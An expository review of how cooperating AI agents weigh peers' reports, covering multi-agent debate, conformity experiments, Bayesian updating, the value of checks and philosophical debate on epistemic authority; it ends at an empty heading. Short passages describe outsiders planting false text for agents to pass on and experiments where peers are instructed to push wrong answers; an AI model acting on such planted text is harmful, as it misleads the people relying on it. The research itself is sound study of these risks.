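# Trust between cooperating AI agents: bad information from peers and the lone correct dissenter

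## How AI agents exchange information and why they must judge it

A language model is a program that takes in text, called its context, and produces a continuation. Developers turn a model into an agent by giving it a task and a way to act. At each step, the model may answer a question, run a search, execute code or send a message. The result goes back into its context, and the model produces the next step. Many systems now put several agents on one job, each with its own context. Agents that work on the same task and have no authority over one another are peers. They may be copies of one model or different models.

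An agent can draw only on what its model learned in training and what is in its context, so anything a peer has found out reaches it as text, which can be wrong. An agent that gives this text more weight than the evidence warrants (over-trust) may drop a correct answer. One that gives it too little weight (under-trust) may keep a mistake that a peer has already corrected.

The first question is how far an agent should believe a single report from a peer. The second is whether a group can pick out a lone correct dissenter, the one member with the right answer when most hold a wrong one. Among agents that share a goal, most bad information is honest error, so looking for a liar will usually not help.

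### Three ways to pool what agents know

In many systems a lead agent divides the job, hands out the parts, collects the reports and writes the final answer. *To trust or not to trust* (He, Dai and colleagues, 2025) tests a version of this with a tree structure, in which agents under the same parent exchange messages and then send the parent a summary. The lead agent doesn't have to read everything, but the summary it judges can easily omit the hesitation or the minority view that would have warned it.

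Open discussion has no such centre. Agents write to one another or to a shared thread until they settle on an answer or run out of turns. Any agent can correct the others, but they can also all pick up the same mistake.

Multi-agent debate is a more structured form of discussion. Agents answer separately, read each other's answers, revise their own over one or more rounds, and usually vote at the end. Despite the name, they don't have to defend assigned sides. To count the vote, a program compares the final answers and returns the most common one, ignoring the reasons behind them. The answers must be in a form the program can match, such as a number or an option letter. A majority is weaker evidence when the agents tend to make the same mistakes.

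### One debate, round by round

*Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2024) sets out the debate procedure that most later work copies or criticises. The procedure is still in use, but the paper's scores are out of date because they come mainly from ChatGPT-3.5. In one of the paper's examples, three agents calculate 3 + 7 × 9 + 19 − 21 × 18, which equals −293.

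In round 1 each agent works alone. Agent 1 answers 378, which is just the last product, 21 × 18. Agent 2 answers −351 and agent 3 answers −357. All three are wrong, and a vote at this point would have no winner.

A program then pastes the other two agents' solutions into each agent's context and prompts that agent to update its response, using the others' opinions "as additional advice".

In round 2, agents 1 and 2 both answer −293. Agent 3 changes its answer from −357 to 19, which is also wrong. The group votes two to one for −293, the correct answer, although no agent had it at the start.

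The published example leaves out the reasoning, but a two-agent debate in the same paper shows how an agent revises its answer. The agents must count the gems in a chest that holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. Agent 2 correctly gets 595, while agent 1 gets 225 by trial and error. After reading agent 2's solution, agent 1 accepts that there are 140 rubies but keeps a faulty rule for the emeralds and gets 560. It doesn't reach 595 until round 3. Agent 2 reads two wrong totals in a row and keeps its answer. Both agents judged well because the solutions contained steps they could check.

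With three agents and two rounds, debate scored 81.8% on arithmetic, against 75.0% for a plain majority vote and 67.0% for a single agent. On grade-school word problems, debate scored 85.0%, voting 81.0% and a single agent 77.0%, and the margins of error for debate and voting overlap. Much of the gain on word problems therefore came from asking several times, and the benefit of the exchange itself is less certain there. Prompts that made agents hold on to their own solutions longer delayed agreement but improved the final answer. Du and colleagues found their agents "agreeable" overall and suggested that training on human feedback might be the cause.

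In another of their examples, two mistaken agents adopt the answer of a single correct one. Asked a puzzle about numbers on the faces of a cube, three agents choose A, C and D. D is right, and in round 2 all three choose it. The result is encouraging, but the case was easy in one respect, because the two mistaken agents disagreed with each other and so the correct agent faced no majority.

### Where the bad information comes from

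The most ordinary source of bad information is a mistake stated with confidence. When copies of the same model gave conflicting answers to a question, Du and colleagues asked the agents how sure they were, and the agents reported high confidence in each answer. A peer's stated certainty may therefore reveal little about whether it is right. In one example, two agents disagree about whether the computer scientist Tomás Lozano-Pérez was born in Spain or Cuba. After one exchange, both say Cuba and attribute this to "further research", though they had read nothing new except each other's answers. Cuba happened to be correct, but Du and colleagues note that agents converge in this way on uncertain facts whether or not the shared answer is right.

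Models also invent facts, and review by a peer doesn't always remove them. In a debate over a short biography of the computer scientist David S. Johnson, one agent credits him with the 2013 Turing Award, which he never received. The agent keeps this claim in its second draft, although its peer's first draft doesn't mention the award. In the same draft, it also copies, almost word for word, its peer's line about Johnson's election to the National Academy of Engineering. Such copying creates another problem, because a reader who sees only the second drafts sees two biographies that agree and can't tell that one agent got the line from the other.

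Stale data is different because the report was once true. An agent reads a file, a price or a test result, another agent changes it, and the first agent keeps reporting the old value. Its message may look normal, and its reasoning may be perfect.

Finally, an outsider can plant text where an agent will read it, for instance on a web page, and the agent may pass it on in good faith. Hu and Qu (2026), in *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, come closest to measuring this. They gave six small open models multiple-choice questions, then showed them a wrong answer in a document and asked again. The models usually abandoned answers they had first got right, even when the source was unreliable. They did so in 80.4% of cases when the wrong answer was in a retrieved reference, 74.8% when it was on an unknown web page, and 67.7% when it was in a corrupted log. These models have at most 9 billion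 parameters and had no means of checking anything, so the rates probably don't carry over to a large model with a search tool.

He and colleagues attribute the weakness to the fact that a peer's message enters a model's context like any other text, with no separate step to check whether the model should believe it. Someone has to add that step through training, instructions or a program that screens the messages.

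### Four outcomes, and why one error trades against the other

An agent that reads a peer's report can accept it or reject it, and the report can be right or wrong.

| | The report is right | The report is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **The agent accepts it** | It gains the right answer, or confirms it | It takes over the error |
| **The agent rejects it** | It misses a correction | It stops the error |

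Researchers call it beneficial revision when an agent changes a wrong answer to a right one after seeing its peers' answers, and harmful revision when it changes a right answer to a wrong one. Conformity, a change towards the answer peers give, covers both. Some papers use the word only for harmful revision. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), for example, counts a response as conformity only when the model gives up a correct answer for the majority's incorrect one. Under that definition, an agent that ignores all its peers gets a perfect score, which is a reason to keep the wider definition.

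He and colleagues built a screening program that makes the choice explicit. It gives each message a score between 0 and 1 for how likely the message is to be defective, for example factually wrong or illogical, and blocks any message whose score exceeds a threshold. Lower the threshold and fewer bad messages get through, but the program also blocks more good ones. Raise it and the reverse happens. Write $a$ for the share of bad messages the program accepts and $r$ for the share of good messages it rejects. He and colleagues choose the threshold that maximises the two rates of correct decisions minus the two rates of error, and since each correct rate is one minus an error rate, this comes to

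$$(1-a) + (1-r) - r - a = 2(1 - a - r).$$

So they minimise the plain sum of $a$ and $r$. That is a reasonable default, but it ignores how common bad messages are and what each error costs. Suppose 10 messages in 100 are bad, and the program accepts 20% of the bad ones and rejects 10% of the good ones. Two errors get in, and the group loses nine useful reports. A stricter setting that accepts only 10% of the bad messages and rejects 30% of the good ones keeps out one more error, at the price of 18 more useful reports. If the error would delete a database, that may be a bargain. (The general rule for weighing a report has to bring in both the odds and the stakes.)

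The same trade-off shows up in models that have no explicit threshold. In Hu and Qu's experiment, models read six lines attributed to numbered persons. They abandoned 57.4% of their right answers when the lines were wrong, and corrected 55.5% of their wrong answers when the lines were right. Presenting the speakers as a panel of expert professors raised these figures to 79.4% and 78.4%. The label made the models more likely to accept both good and bad reports, but no better at telling them apart.

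*Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (Weng, Chen and Wang, 2025) compares models. Each model answered reasoning questions alone, and then in a separate run after six peers had all given either the right answer or the same wrong one.

| Model | Wrong answers corrected when peers are right | Right answers lost when peers are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 98.7% | 95.3% |
| Qwen2-72B | 56.1% | 28.9% |
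| Llama3-8B | 70.9% | 61.1% |
| Llama3-70B | 35.9% | 14.7% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 32.3% | 35.3% |
| Llama3.1-70B | 12.0% | 9.2% |
| Llama3.1-405B | 29.0% | 10.0% |

Qwen2-7B accepts nearly everything, so it gives up right answers along with wrong ones, while Llama3.1-70B accepts very little and so misses most corrections. Llama3.1-405B takes about as many corrections as Llama3.1-8B (29.0% against 32.3%) but loses far fewer right answers (10.0% against 35.3%). For a given ability to tell right reports from wrong ones, reducing one error increases the other, but a model with better ability can reduce both. The gap between the two columns is only a rough measure of that ability, because one column covers questions the model first got wrong and the other covers questions it first got right.

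### The human precedent

Researchers borrowed much of this set-up from social psychology. Asch (1955), in *Opinions and Social Pressure*, placed a student in a group of seven to nine and had each member say aloud which of three lines matched a fourth. All the others were working for the experimenter, and on 12 of 18 trials they gave the same wrong answer. People who judge such lines alone err less than 1% of the time. Asch's 123 subjects went along with the majority in 36.8% of their answers on those trials, though about a quarter of them never did. Errors rose from 3.6% with one opponent to 13.6% with two and 31.8% with three, and larger majorities added little. When one other member answered truthfully, subjects erred only a quarter as often as they did against a unanimous majority. Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, repeated the line task and found 33% errors,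 or 25% when they paid subjects for accuracy.

In the same year as Asch's article, Deutsch and Gerard's *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* separated two motives for yielding to a group. Informational influence means accepting what others say as evidence about reality, and normative influence means going along with what others expect. Informational influence can be sensible. As Deutsch and Gerard point out, someone with closed eyes would do well to rely on several people who all report the same line. To isolate normative influence, they had subjects answer from behind partitions by pressing a button. Over 24 rigged judgements, the average number of errors fell only from 7.08 face to face to 5.92. When they promised theatre tickets to the groups with the fewest errors, the average rose to 12.47, even though subjects now shared the goal of being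 accurate. About half of those subjects mentioned a sense of obligation to the others. When subjects first wrote down their own answers on a signed sheet, the average fell to 2.52 face to face and 1.38 behind partitions.

Hu and Qu's main result is a reason to treat the clear resemblance between Asch's experiment and a group of agents as only an analogy. They removed the peers and inserted the unattributed line "The answer is B" six times. Models gave up 66.5% of their right answers, compared with 57.4% when numbered persons made the same claim and 10.3% when the models were just asked to double-check. Most of the effect on these models came from a repeated sentence rather than from pressure by other people, as in Asch's experiment.

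Social wording can itself affect how often models conform. Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, had six models vote on whether a meeting should display apples or bananas, a question with no right answer, so the models had little to learn from others' votes. Four of the six sided with their peers more often when told that the ballot would carry names, and five did when also told that the vote would count in a later evaluation. These models may be reproducing how people in their training text behave when someone is watching, and the votes alone can't show whether anything like a wish for approval caused them. Asking the model doesn't settle this either. Asch could interview his subjects (who underestimated how often they had yielded), but *Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* (2025) cautions that a model's account of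 why it conformed probably reflects patterns in its training text and not its actual motive.

A secret ballot relieves a person of some of the pressure to conform, but hiding the agents' names would have done little to help the models Hu and Qu tested, because the wrong answer would still be in their context.

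## How much weight a peer's report deserves

An agent usually can't choose whether a peer's answer enters its context, but it can decide how much weight to give that answer. Calibrated trust means relying on a peer as much as the evidence about its reliability and the consequences of an error justify. Over-trust and under-trust are departures from that amount, so identifying either one requires a way to calculate it. For a yes/no question, we can use a short rule that follows from Bayes' theorem, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence.

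### What a dissenting peer should do to an agent's confidence

Suppose an agent thinks the answer is yes, and puts the probability that it is right at $p$. It's easier to work with odds, which are the probability of being right divided by the probability of being wrong, or $p/(1-p)$. A peer of accuracy $r$ gives the right answer with probability $r$, whichever answer that is. Now the peer says no. If the agent is right, the peer has made a mistake, which happens with probability $1-r$. If the agent is wrong, the peer is correct, which happens with probability $r$. The agent should therefore multiply its odds by the ratio of the two:

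$$\frac{p_{\text{new}}}{1-p_{\text{new}}}=\frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{1-r}{r}$$

Each further independent peer who disagrees adds another factor of $(1-r)/r$, and each one who agrees adds the inverse, $r/(1-r)$.

An agent with confidence 0.8 has odds of 4 that its answer is right. Each dissenting peer with accuracy 0.7 multiplies those odds by 3/7. After one dissent the odds are 1.71, a confidence of 0.63, so the agent should keep its answer but hold it less firmly. After two, the odds are 0.73 and the confidence is 0.42, so the agent should switch.

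A single dissenter should change the agent's answer only if the peer's accuracy is higher than the agent's confidence. A peer with accuracy 0.5 should have no effect, because its answers are no better than coin flips. An agent that starts with confidence 0.95 should keep its answer if three peers with accuracy 0.7 disagree, and change it if a fourth does too.

The rule also affects how we should interpret experiments on conformity. In one, Weng and colleagues showed models six peers who all gave the same wrong answer. If six peers were independent and each was right 70% of the time, an agent that was 99% sure of its answer to a yes/no question should become only 38% sure and switch. So an agent that gives up a correct answer may still have judged well, depending on what it had reason to believe about its peers.

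The rule makes three strong assumptions. The first is that the agent knows $r$, but in practice it has to estimate it, usually from the peer's past performance. An error in that estimate can change the decision. If the two dissenters have an accuracy of 0.6 instead of 0.7, the agent ends at 0.64 and should keep its answer. The second assumption is independence, meaning that once the true answer is fixed, one agent's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. If the second peer copied the first, its report adds nothing and the agent should stay at 0.63. Copies of one model often fail this condition too. The third assumption is honest reporting. Agents that share a goal have little reason to lie, but a peer also breaks this assumption if it adjusts its answer to fit what others have written instead of reporting what it found itself.

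The agent's own confidence of 0.8 must also be accurate. If agents who report 0.8 are right only 60% of the time, the starting odds are 1.5, and one dissenter with accuracy 0.7 is enough to justify switching. The agents that Du and colleagues studied reported high confidence in answers that contradicted each other, so their stated confidence would have been a poor input to the formula.

### Believing a report and relying on it

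The rule gives the probability that a report is true, but whether to act on the report also depends on what the agent stands to gain or lose. Suppose a peer reports that a backup is complete, so the agent can delete the old database. The agent puts the chance that the report is true at 0.95. Deleting the database saves 1 unit of storage cost, but deleting it without a backup loses 100 units. The expected loss from deleting is 0.05 × 100 = 5 units, against 1 unit for leaving the database alone. So the agent should believe the report but keep the old database.

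It might do better to check. A check that shows for certain whether the backup exists lets the agent delete the database in the 95% of cases where that is safe, and it pays the storage cost only in the other 5%. The expected cost falls from 1 unit to 0.05, so the check is worth buying at any price below 0.95. In general, the value of a check before its fee is

$$B=(\text{expected loss of the best choice now})-(\text{average expected loss of the best choice after the result}).$$

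An agent should buy the check only if $B$ is greater than the price. $B$ is zero if the same choice would be best after every possible result, even if the result could greatly change the agent's beliefs.

Suppose the agent with confidence 0.8 can ask one peer of accuracy 0.7. The agent's confidence falls to 0.63 if the peer disagrees and rises to 0.90 if the peer agrees. It keeps its answer either way, so asking is worth nothing if it can't consult another peer afterwards. Asking two peers is worth something, because both will disagree with the agent 17% of the time and it will then switch. Switching corrects a wrong answer in 9.8% of all cases and replaces a right one with a wrong one in 7.2%, a net gain of 2.6 percentage points. If a wrong answer loses 10 units, the two reports together are worth 0.26 units. An agent that valued each report separately would never ask for the first one,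 so it has to look more than one step ahead.

### How well models make these choices

Chu and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, tested seven models on decisions of this kind. They wrote 324 scenarios in which a model works with fallible partners and makes three decisions in a row, such as whether to hand over a job, pay for a test, help a partner improve or take the work back. Each partner is a set of probabilities rather than a language model, and the prompt describes the partner's behavior, the cost of each action and the loss from each failure. Chu and Huang could therefore go through every possible sequence of choices and results to compute which action had the lowest expected total cost at each point.

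In one scenario, a partner has three jobs to do, of types X, Y and X in that order. For each type, there is a 70% chance that the partner is good, meaning it succeeds 90% of the time. Otherwise it is weak and succeeds 30% of the time. The model can delegate a job for free and see the result, or pay for a backup that guarantees success but reveals nothing about the partner. After the first job, a software change has a 40% chance of resetting the partner's ability at X, making it equally likely to be good or weak.

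If the first job succeeds, the chance that the partner is good at X rises to 0.875, then falls to 0.725 after allowing for the software change. The last job then has a 73.5% chance of success. Since failure would cost 12, delegating has an expected loss of 3.18, which is less than the backup's fee of 3.50. If the first job fails, the same steps give an expected loss of 5.88, and the model should pay for the backup. Results on job Y should make no difference, because ability at Y is independent of ability at X.

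| Model | All three decisions optimal | Needless tests bought (of 32) | Useful tests skipped (of 42) | Paid a little to learn early (of 15) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9% | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 81.5% | 26 | 0 | 12 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 77.8% | 5 | 2 | 9 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.7% | 13 | 4 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 62.3% | 29 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58.3% | 21 | 8 | 0 |
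| Qwen3.8 27B | 56.5% | 14 | 5 | 3 |

GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, made all three decisions optimally in 314 of the 324 scenarios, so near-perfect choices are possible in this setting. The figures for DeepSeek and Qwen make their choices look somewhat worse than they were, because a reply that the scoring program couldn't read ended the scenario and counted as an error. DeepSeek missed 82 later decisions this way, and Qwen missed 98.

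The test columns come from 74 scenarios in which the model could pay to test either of two contributors before work began, and one of the two might be replaced later. In 32 of these scenarios the best choice was to skip the test, but the models bought a total of 108 tests there, 107 of them on the contributor who was staying. Sixty-one of the 108 tests had no value even before the fee, as with the single peer who can't change the agent's answer. The others had some value, but less than the fee. In one scenario, an archive team could pay 0.30 to test a source, but the test reduced the expected later loss by only 0.046. Every model except Sol bought it. The source then succeeded in Gemini's run, and Gemini chose well from there on, so anyone who looked only at how the job went would have missed the mistake.

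Models also failed to learn about their advisers from ordinary work. In a route-planning scenario, the model could reserve the routes of two advisers at an expected initial cost of 1.837, or rely on one adviser at 1.860. Reserving both reveals only whether at least one route worked. Relying on one adviser shows whether that adviser was right, which improves later decisions and lowers the expected total cost from 9.282 to 8.681. The last column of the table counts how often each model chose the option with the slightly higher initial cost, over 15 scenarios where that choice lowered the expected total.

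Claude Sonnet 5 did so only once, although it bought 29 of the 32 needless tests. In seven cases, Chu and Huang could offer comparable information as a paid audit. Sonnet made the best choice in all seven audit versions and the wrong choice in all seven versions where the information came from the work itself. These results don't show a model that is simply too trusting or too suspicious. They also make the number of checks an awkward measure of trust without some standard for how many were worth buying. Chen (2026), in *Trust Between AI Agents*, measures trust by comparing what an agent pays to verify its partner with what it pays when it has no memory of that partner. This can show whether trust rose or fell, but not whether it started at the right level.

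Chu and Huang found a related mistake when they gave models two versions of the same history, one in which the partner had succeeded and one in which it had failed. In one pair, the cheapest choice after a success was to keep the basic contract, and after a failure it was to move to a performance contract, which costs more but can bring extra effort. Gemini and Sonnet chose the performance contract after the success and an even more protective guaranteed contract after the failure. They adjusted in the right direction but bought too much protection both times.

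To test whether the models' errors came from getting the probabilities wrong, Chu and Huang reran 24 of the scenarios and gave the models the exact probabilities at each step. The results were mixed. GPT-6 Luna corrected four of its six errors but made three new ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected six of eight and made five new ones. Qwen went from 12 fully optimal scenarios to 20, but much of that gain came from giving more readable replies. Among decisions where both of its replies were valid, two improved and none got worse. The numbers are small and each model ran each scenario once, so some of the changes could be chance. Still, the remaining errors suggest that part of the difficulty is turning a probability into a decision.

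The main limit on these results is that the scenarios state each partner's behaviour rules. In real work, nobody tells an agent that its peer succeeds 90% of the time on one kind of job and might have changed recently. Sol's score shows that it can make a good decision when given a description of a partner's reliability, but is much weaker evidence that it could work out that description for itself. The models also had no tools, so the weaker ones might do better if they could run the calculation as code.

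### Replacing one's own judgement or weighing the expert's

Under the updating rule, an agent treats a peer's answer as evidence to combine with whatever else it knows. Some philosophers argue that a recognised expert's view should instead replace one's own judgement altogether. Their argument doesn't apply to near-equals, since, as Jäger (2022) points out in *Epistemic Authority*, someone who is right 80% of the time is not normally an authority for someone who is right 78% of the time. But agents on the same task can differ by much more than that, for instance when only one has the specialist training the task needs.

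The case for replacement comes from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz. Lackey (2018), in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, calls it the track record argument. Suppose you make more mistakes than the expert over some range of questions, and you have no other relevant information. If you form your own view first and then give the expert's view some extra weight, your error rate falls to the expert's when you end up adopting the expert's answer, but stays at your own higher rate when you don't. So you can reach the expert's level only if you defer every time.

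Linda Zagzebski's *Epistemic Authority* (2012) applies an idea about political authority to belief. On her view, the fact that an authority believes something is a reason that "replaces my other reasons" rather than being added to them. You don't have to forget your own reasons, but you stop weighing them. She also holds that if the authority had believed the opposite, you would have had reason to believe that instead. She supports the argument with experiments in which a light flashes green 75% of the time and the subject has to predict the next colour. Rats always choose green and are right 75% of the time. People tend to predict green on about 75% of trials. If their guesses are unrelated to the actual sequence, they are right only 62.5% of the time (0.75² + 0.25²).

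Lackey mainly objects that someone who has set all other evidence aside can't notice when the expert is badly wrong. Zagzebski's own example is a doctor who prescribes 4,000 pills an hour. She replies that you trust your belief that this is too many pills more than you trust the doctor, so the doctor stops being an authority for you. Lackey answers that reaching this conclusion requires weighing what the doctor said against what you already know. Replacement also gives no guidance when two experts contradict each other. In the rat example, a person who gave the expert's view enough weight that it always won would do equally well without discarding any evidence, and one who followed the expert except when the advice was highly doubtful could do better.

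Grundmann, who defends replacement, replies in *Preemptive Authority* that an expert's claim can sound outrageous and still be true, so sounding outrageous is not by itself a reason to reject it. This matters for a lone correct dissenter, whose answer may look absurd to peers who have all made the same mistake. Grundmann thinks a layperson can still reject some outrageous-sounding claims without judging the subject matter. As Jäger describes the proposal, the layperson can look for disagreement among experts, errors of logic, or conflict with what is known in another field. Jäger objects that these signs will sometimes be missing, and that a thoroughly misguided community may have no dissenting experts.

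A person who weighs an expert's view against other considerations may be a bad judge of when to overrule the expert. Lackey concedes that this objection has intuitive force, and gives the example of someone who is poor at recognising sexist remarks and has a colleague who is excellent at it. If that person treats the colleague's view as one consideration among many, they will decide how much it counts using the same unreliable judgement that made them need the colleague's help.

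Whether an agent should always defer to a better peer or weigh the peer's answer against its own depends on how well its confidence separates its good answers from its bad ones. Suppose an expert is right on 90% of yes/no questions, while you are 98% sure of your answer on one question in ten and 60% sure on the rest. If your confidence is accurate and your errors are independent of the expert's, you should follow yourself where you are 98% sure and the expert elsewhere. You would then be right 90.8% of the time, slightly more than the 90% you would get by always deferring. But if you are right only 60% of the time when you feel 98% sure, the same policy gives 87%, and you should have deferred. Raz's argument assumes you have no information about which of your judgements are good, and once you have some, weighing can do better. For models that are equally confident in contradictory answers,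 always following a clearly better peer may be safer.

Lackey thinks we should always treat experts as advisors, like expert witnesses at a trial, whose testimony the jurors weigh with the rest of the evidence. Even someone who can't tell which of two experts is right can often tell which one explains the matter better and answers questions about it. I would give this less weight when judging language models, because they can explain a wrong answer very clearly.

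The dispute isn't settled. *Expertise and Authority* (2019) defends a version of the authority view against Lackey's criticisms, and *Making sense of epistemic authority* (2025) tries to organize the debate. Jäger describes a moderate position on which replacement is sometimes appropriate, for instance when a person is clueless about a topic and knows that the authority is highly reliable. The updating rule gives much the same result, since a report from a peer with accuracy 0.99 will outweigh almost any contrary evidence held by an agent with accuracy 0.55.

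Defenders of replacement argue that if the expert has already considered your reasons, adding them to the expert's verdict counts the same evidence twice. Jäger isn't convinced, because learning that an expert relies on a reason can show that the reason is a good one. The worry is more concrete for AI agents, because two agents that have read the same web page don't have two independent pieces of evidence, and the formula will overstate their case if it counts them separately.

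### Vigilance without distrust

People rarely do this arithmetic, though they learn much of what they know from others. In *Epistemic Vigilance*, Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) propose that humans have a set of mental mechanisms, called epistemic vigilance, for guarding against misinformation. They describe vigilance as the opposite of blind trust, not of trust itself. They compare it to walking down a crowded street, where we trust strangers not to bump into us but still casually watch where they are going, and pay closer attention when someone seems distracted. That low level of monitoring makes it reasonable to walk down the street.

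Sperber and colleagues say a reliable informant must be both competent and benevolent, which means having genuine information and intending to share it. For humans, they think benevolence is the bigger problem, because other people are mistaken about as often as we are but may have an interest in deceiving us. For agents that share a goal, the main worry is competence. Sperber and colleagues say that whether vigilance about competence is worthwhile depends on how much effort it takes and how reliable it is. Whether a check is worth running depends on the same condition.

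Calibrating trust precisely takes a lot of effort, since the same informant can be reliable on one topic and not on another. Sperber and colleagues note that people often fall back on a general impression. In one experiment they cite, judgments of a face's trustworthiness made after a tenth of a second had a correlation of 0.73 with judgments made without a time limit. This shows that such impressions form quickly, but not whether they are correct. An agent takes a similar shortcut when it trusts a peer because of an expert label, as the models that Hu and Qu tested often did.

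Sperber et al. also separate understanding a message from accepting it. A listener has to interpret a claim as if it might be true, but this trust is tentative, and a parallel process can still produce reasons to doubt the claim. He et al. suggest that language models have no such separate process for a peer's message. The comparison is loose, because Sperber et al. offer a hypothesis about human minds, more as a programme for research than as an established result.

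An agent can be vigilant about a message's source or its content. The updating rule covers only the source, because it uses the peer's accuracy and answer but ignores any reasons the peer gives. But someone who presents a logical argument wants the listener to accept the conclusion because it follows from the premises, which doesn't require trusting the speaker. An agent that can verify each step of a peer's calculation may accept the result even if the peer's accuracy is 0.5. If the correct agent in the gem-counting debate had sent only its total, the other agent could have judged that total only by its peer's reliability.

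## Over-trust: giving up a right answer because peers disagree

Most experiments on over-trust show a model the same wrong answer from several peers, with little or no argument for it, and count how often the model gives up a right answer. The counts are often high, but a high count doesn't by itself show over-trust, because under the updating rule an agent should sometimes switch.

### Six peers against one model

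*Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (Qu, Fu and Hu, 2026) measures harmful and beneficial revision in the same set-up. It reports harmful revision as a share of the answers a model first got right, and beneficial revision as a share of those it first got wrong.

The experiment tested four open-weight models, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, on 2,500 multiple-choice questions from seven datasets, including logic puzzles, school science and common misconceptions. Each model first answered alone. It then saw one-line answers from six invented people, such as "Mary: I go with (B)", and answered again with its first answer still in its context.

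In the mixed condition, three of the six peers gave the right answer and the other three each gave a different wrong one. In the two unanimous conditions, all six gave either the right answer or the same wrong one. Compared with mixed peers, unanimous wrong peers raised harmful revision from 15.6% to 62.9%, and unanimous right peers raised beneficial revision from 32.7% to 51.5%. In a regression that allowed for differences between models and tasks, agreement on a wrong answer multiplied the odds of a harmful revision by 28.5, while agreement on the right answer multiplied the odds of a beneficial one by 5.2.

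These averages hide very different models:

| Model | Harmful, mixed peers | Harmful, all wrong | Beneficial, mixed peers | Beneficial, all right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.1% | 95.5% | 55.6% | 98.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.8% | 79.6% | 44.0% | 59.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 51.7% | 61.3% | 24.4% | 39.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 10.5% | 18.4% | 3.2% | 5.0% |

Qwen follows a unanimous group almost everywhere, while Gemma rarely changes its answers. Mistral goes against the overall pattern because its beneficial revisions rise more than its harmful ones, by 15.5 points compared with 9.6. Mistral also changed 44.3% of its answers when all six peers said they were unsure, so much of its switching probably has little to do with the peers' views.

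Wrong peers also made models' mistakes more alike. When the peers agreed on a wrong answer, 56.8% of the models' wrong first answers changed to that answer.

### Whether models are easier to mislead than to correct

Qu and colleagues conclude that peer agreement misleads models much more easily than it corrects them, but they give two reasons for caution. The peers offered no explanations, so they didn't help a model work out a question it couldn't solve. The questions a model first missed were also probably harder than the ones it first got right.

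Another problem is that the mixed condition favors the right answer, giving it three votes and each wrong answer one. This should already prevent some harmful revisions and prompt some beneficial ones, so using the condition as a baseline makes the effect of wrong agreement look larger and the effect of right agreement look smaller. Qwen's harmful revisions rise by 91.4 points from this baseline and its beneficial ones by 42.6, yet it ends up following wrong and right groups about equally often. The other three models still lose right answers more often than they correct wrong ones when we compare only the final rates.

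Weng and colleagues had earlier found the opposite in six of the seven models they compared. Those models corrected a larger share of their wrong answers when peers were right than the share of right answers they gave up when peers were wrong. Their comparison has the same problem with difficulty, but it shows that the asymmetry isn't a general property of language models.

*Not All Flips Are Conformity* (Hao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a fair test of how often peers change a model's answer. Five copies of GPT-4o answered 4,900 questions from MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions with up to ten options. On the 1,040 questions where the copies disagreed, each copy answered again under three separate conditions: alone, with its peers' answers, and with their answers and reasoning. When the copies reconsidered alone, 37% of the answers changed. Of the answers that stayed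 the same, 29.3% changed to a peer's answer when the copy saw only its peers' answers. Of those 960 changes, 349 corrected an error, 295 introduced one, and 316 replaced one wrong answer with another.

Hao and colleagues then compared agents that had started right with agents that had started wrong and had at least one correct peer, weighting the two groups to match on how many peers supported the agent's own answer. The agents that started wrong switched to a correct answer in 33.1% of cases, while those that started right switched to a wrong one in 24.4%. When agents also saw their peers' reasoning, the figures were 40.4% and 32.1%. So with support held equal, GPT-4o was easier to correct than to mislead. However, 49.2% of the initially wrong agents that had kept their answer when reconsidering alone had no correct peer. A group can therefore spread more errors than corrections even if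 each member responds better to a correct peer, because the members that are wrong may not have one.

Hao and colleagues repeated the comparison of raw counts across eight combinations of model and dataset. Corrections were at least as common as new errors in all eight, but only the main GPT-4o result could be statistically distinguished from chance. I think the claim that models are "easier to mislead than to correct" fits some small models in one kind of experiment and shouldn't be taken as a general rule.

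### How the number of wrong peers matters

*Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (Hussain and Nielbo, 2026) tests how 23 open-weight models with 14 to 70 billion parameters respond to different numbers of peers. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam set, the models gave up 11.2% of their right answers when one peer was wrong and 22.8% when four peers gave the same wrong answer. On SimpleQA, which asks for short facts without offering options, the rates were 42.5% and 71.0%. When one peer in an otherwise wrong group answered correctly, the SimpleQA rate fell to 54.9%.

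In *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*, Ko, Shin and colleagues (2026) studied a deciding agent that reads five peers' answers and reasoning, then gives the final answer. They instructed some peers to argue for a particular wrong option. The table shows the deciding agent's accuracy on science and mathematics questions from MMLU-Pro, and on questions about race from BBQ, a test of social bias. The right answer to these BBQ questions is "unknown", because the text doesn't give enough information to choose between two people.

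| Deciding agent and questions | 0 wrong peers | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, science and maths | 53.8% | 51.0% | 47.8% | 41.2% | 29.3% | 19.5% |
| Gemma3 12B, science and maths | 38.2% | 37.8% | 34.2% | 20.3% | 10.3% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4o, BBQ race | 99.0% | 98.9% | 98.7% | 88.2% | 47.4% | 23.7% |
| o4-mini, BBQ race | 99.0% | 98.8% | 98.6% | 66.8% | 54.7% | 27.8% |

Accuracy fell only slightly with one or two wrong peers, but sharply once wrong peers were in the majority. OpenAI's o4-mini, which works through a problem before it answers, did no better than GPT-4o with three wrong peers and only slightly better with four or five.

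Ko and colleagues told the deciding agent to choose an answer "based on the responses generated by other agents", and the prompt didn't include any earlier answer from the agent itself. If all five responses favour one option, choosing that option is close to following instructions. The experiment shows how a coordinator might behave when its job is to combine reports, but is weaker evidence that an agent would abandon a conclusion it had already reached.

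### When one peer can sway the decision

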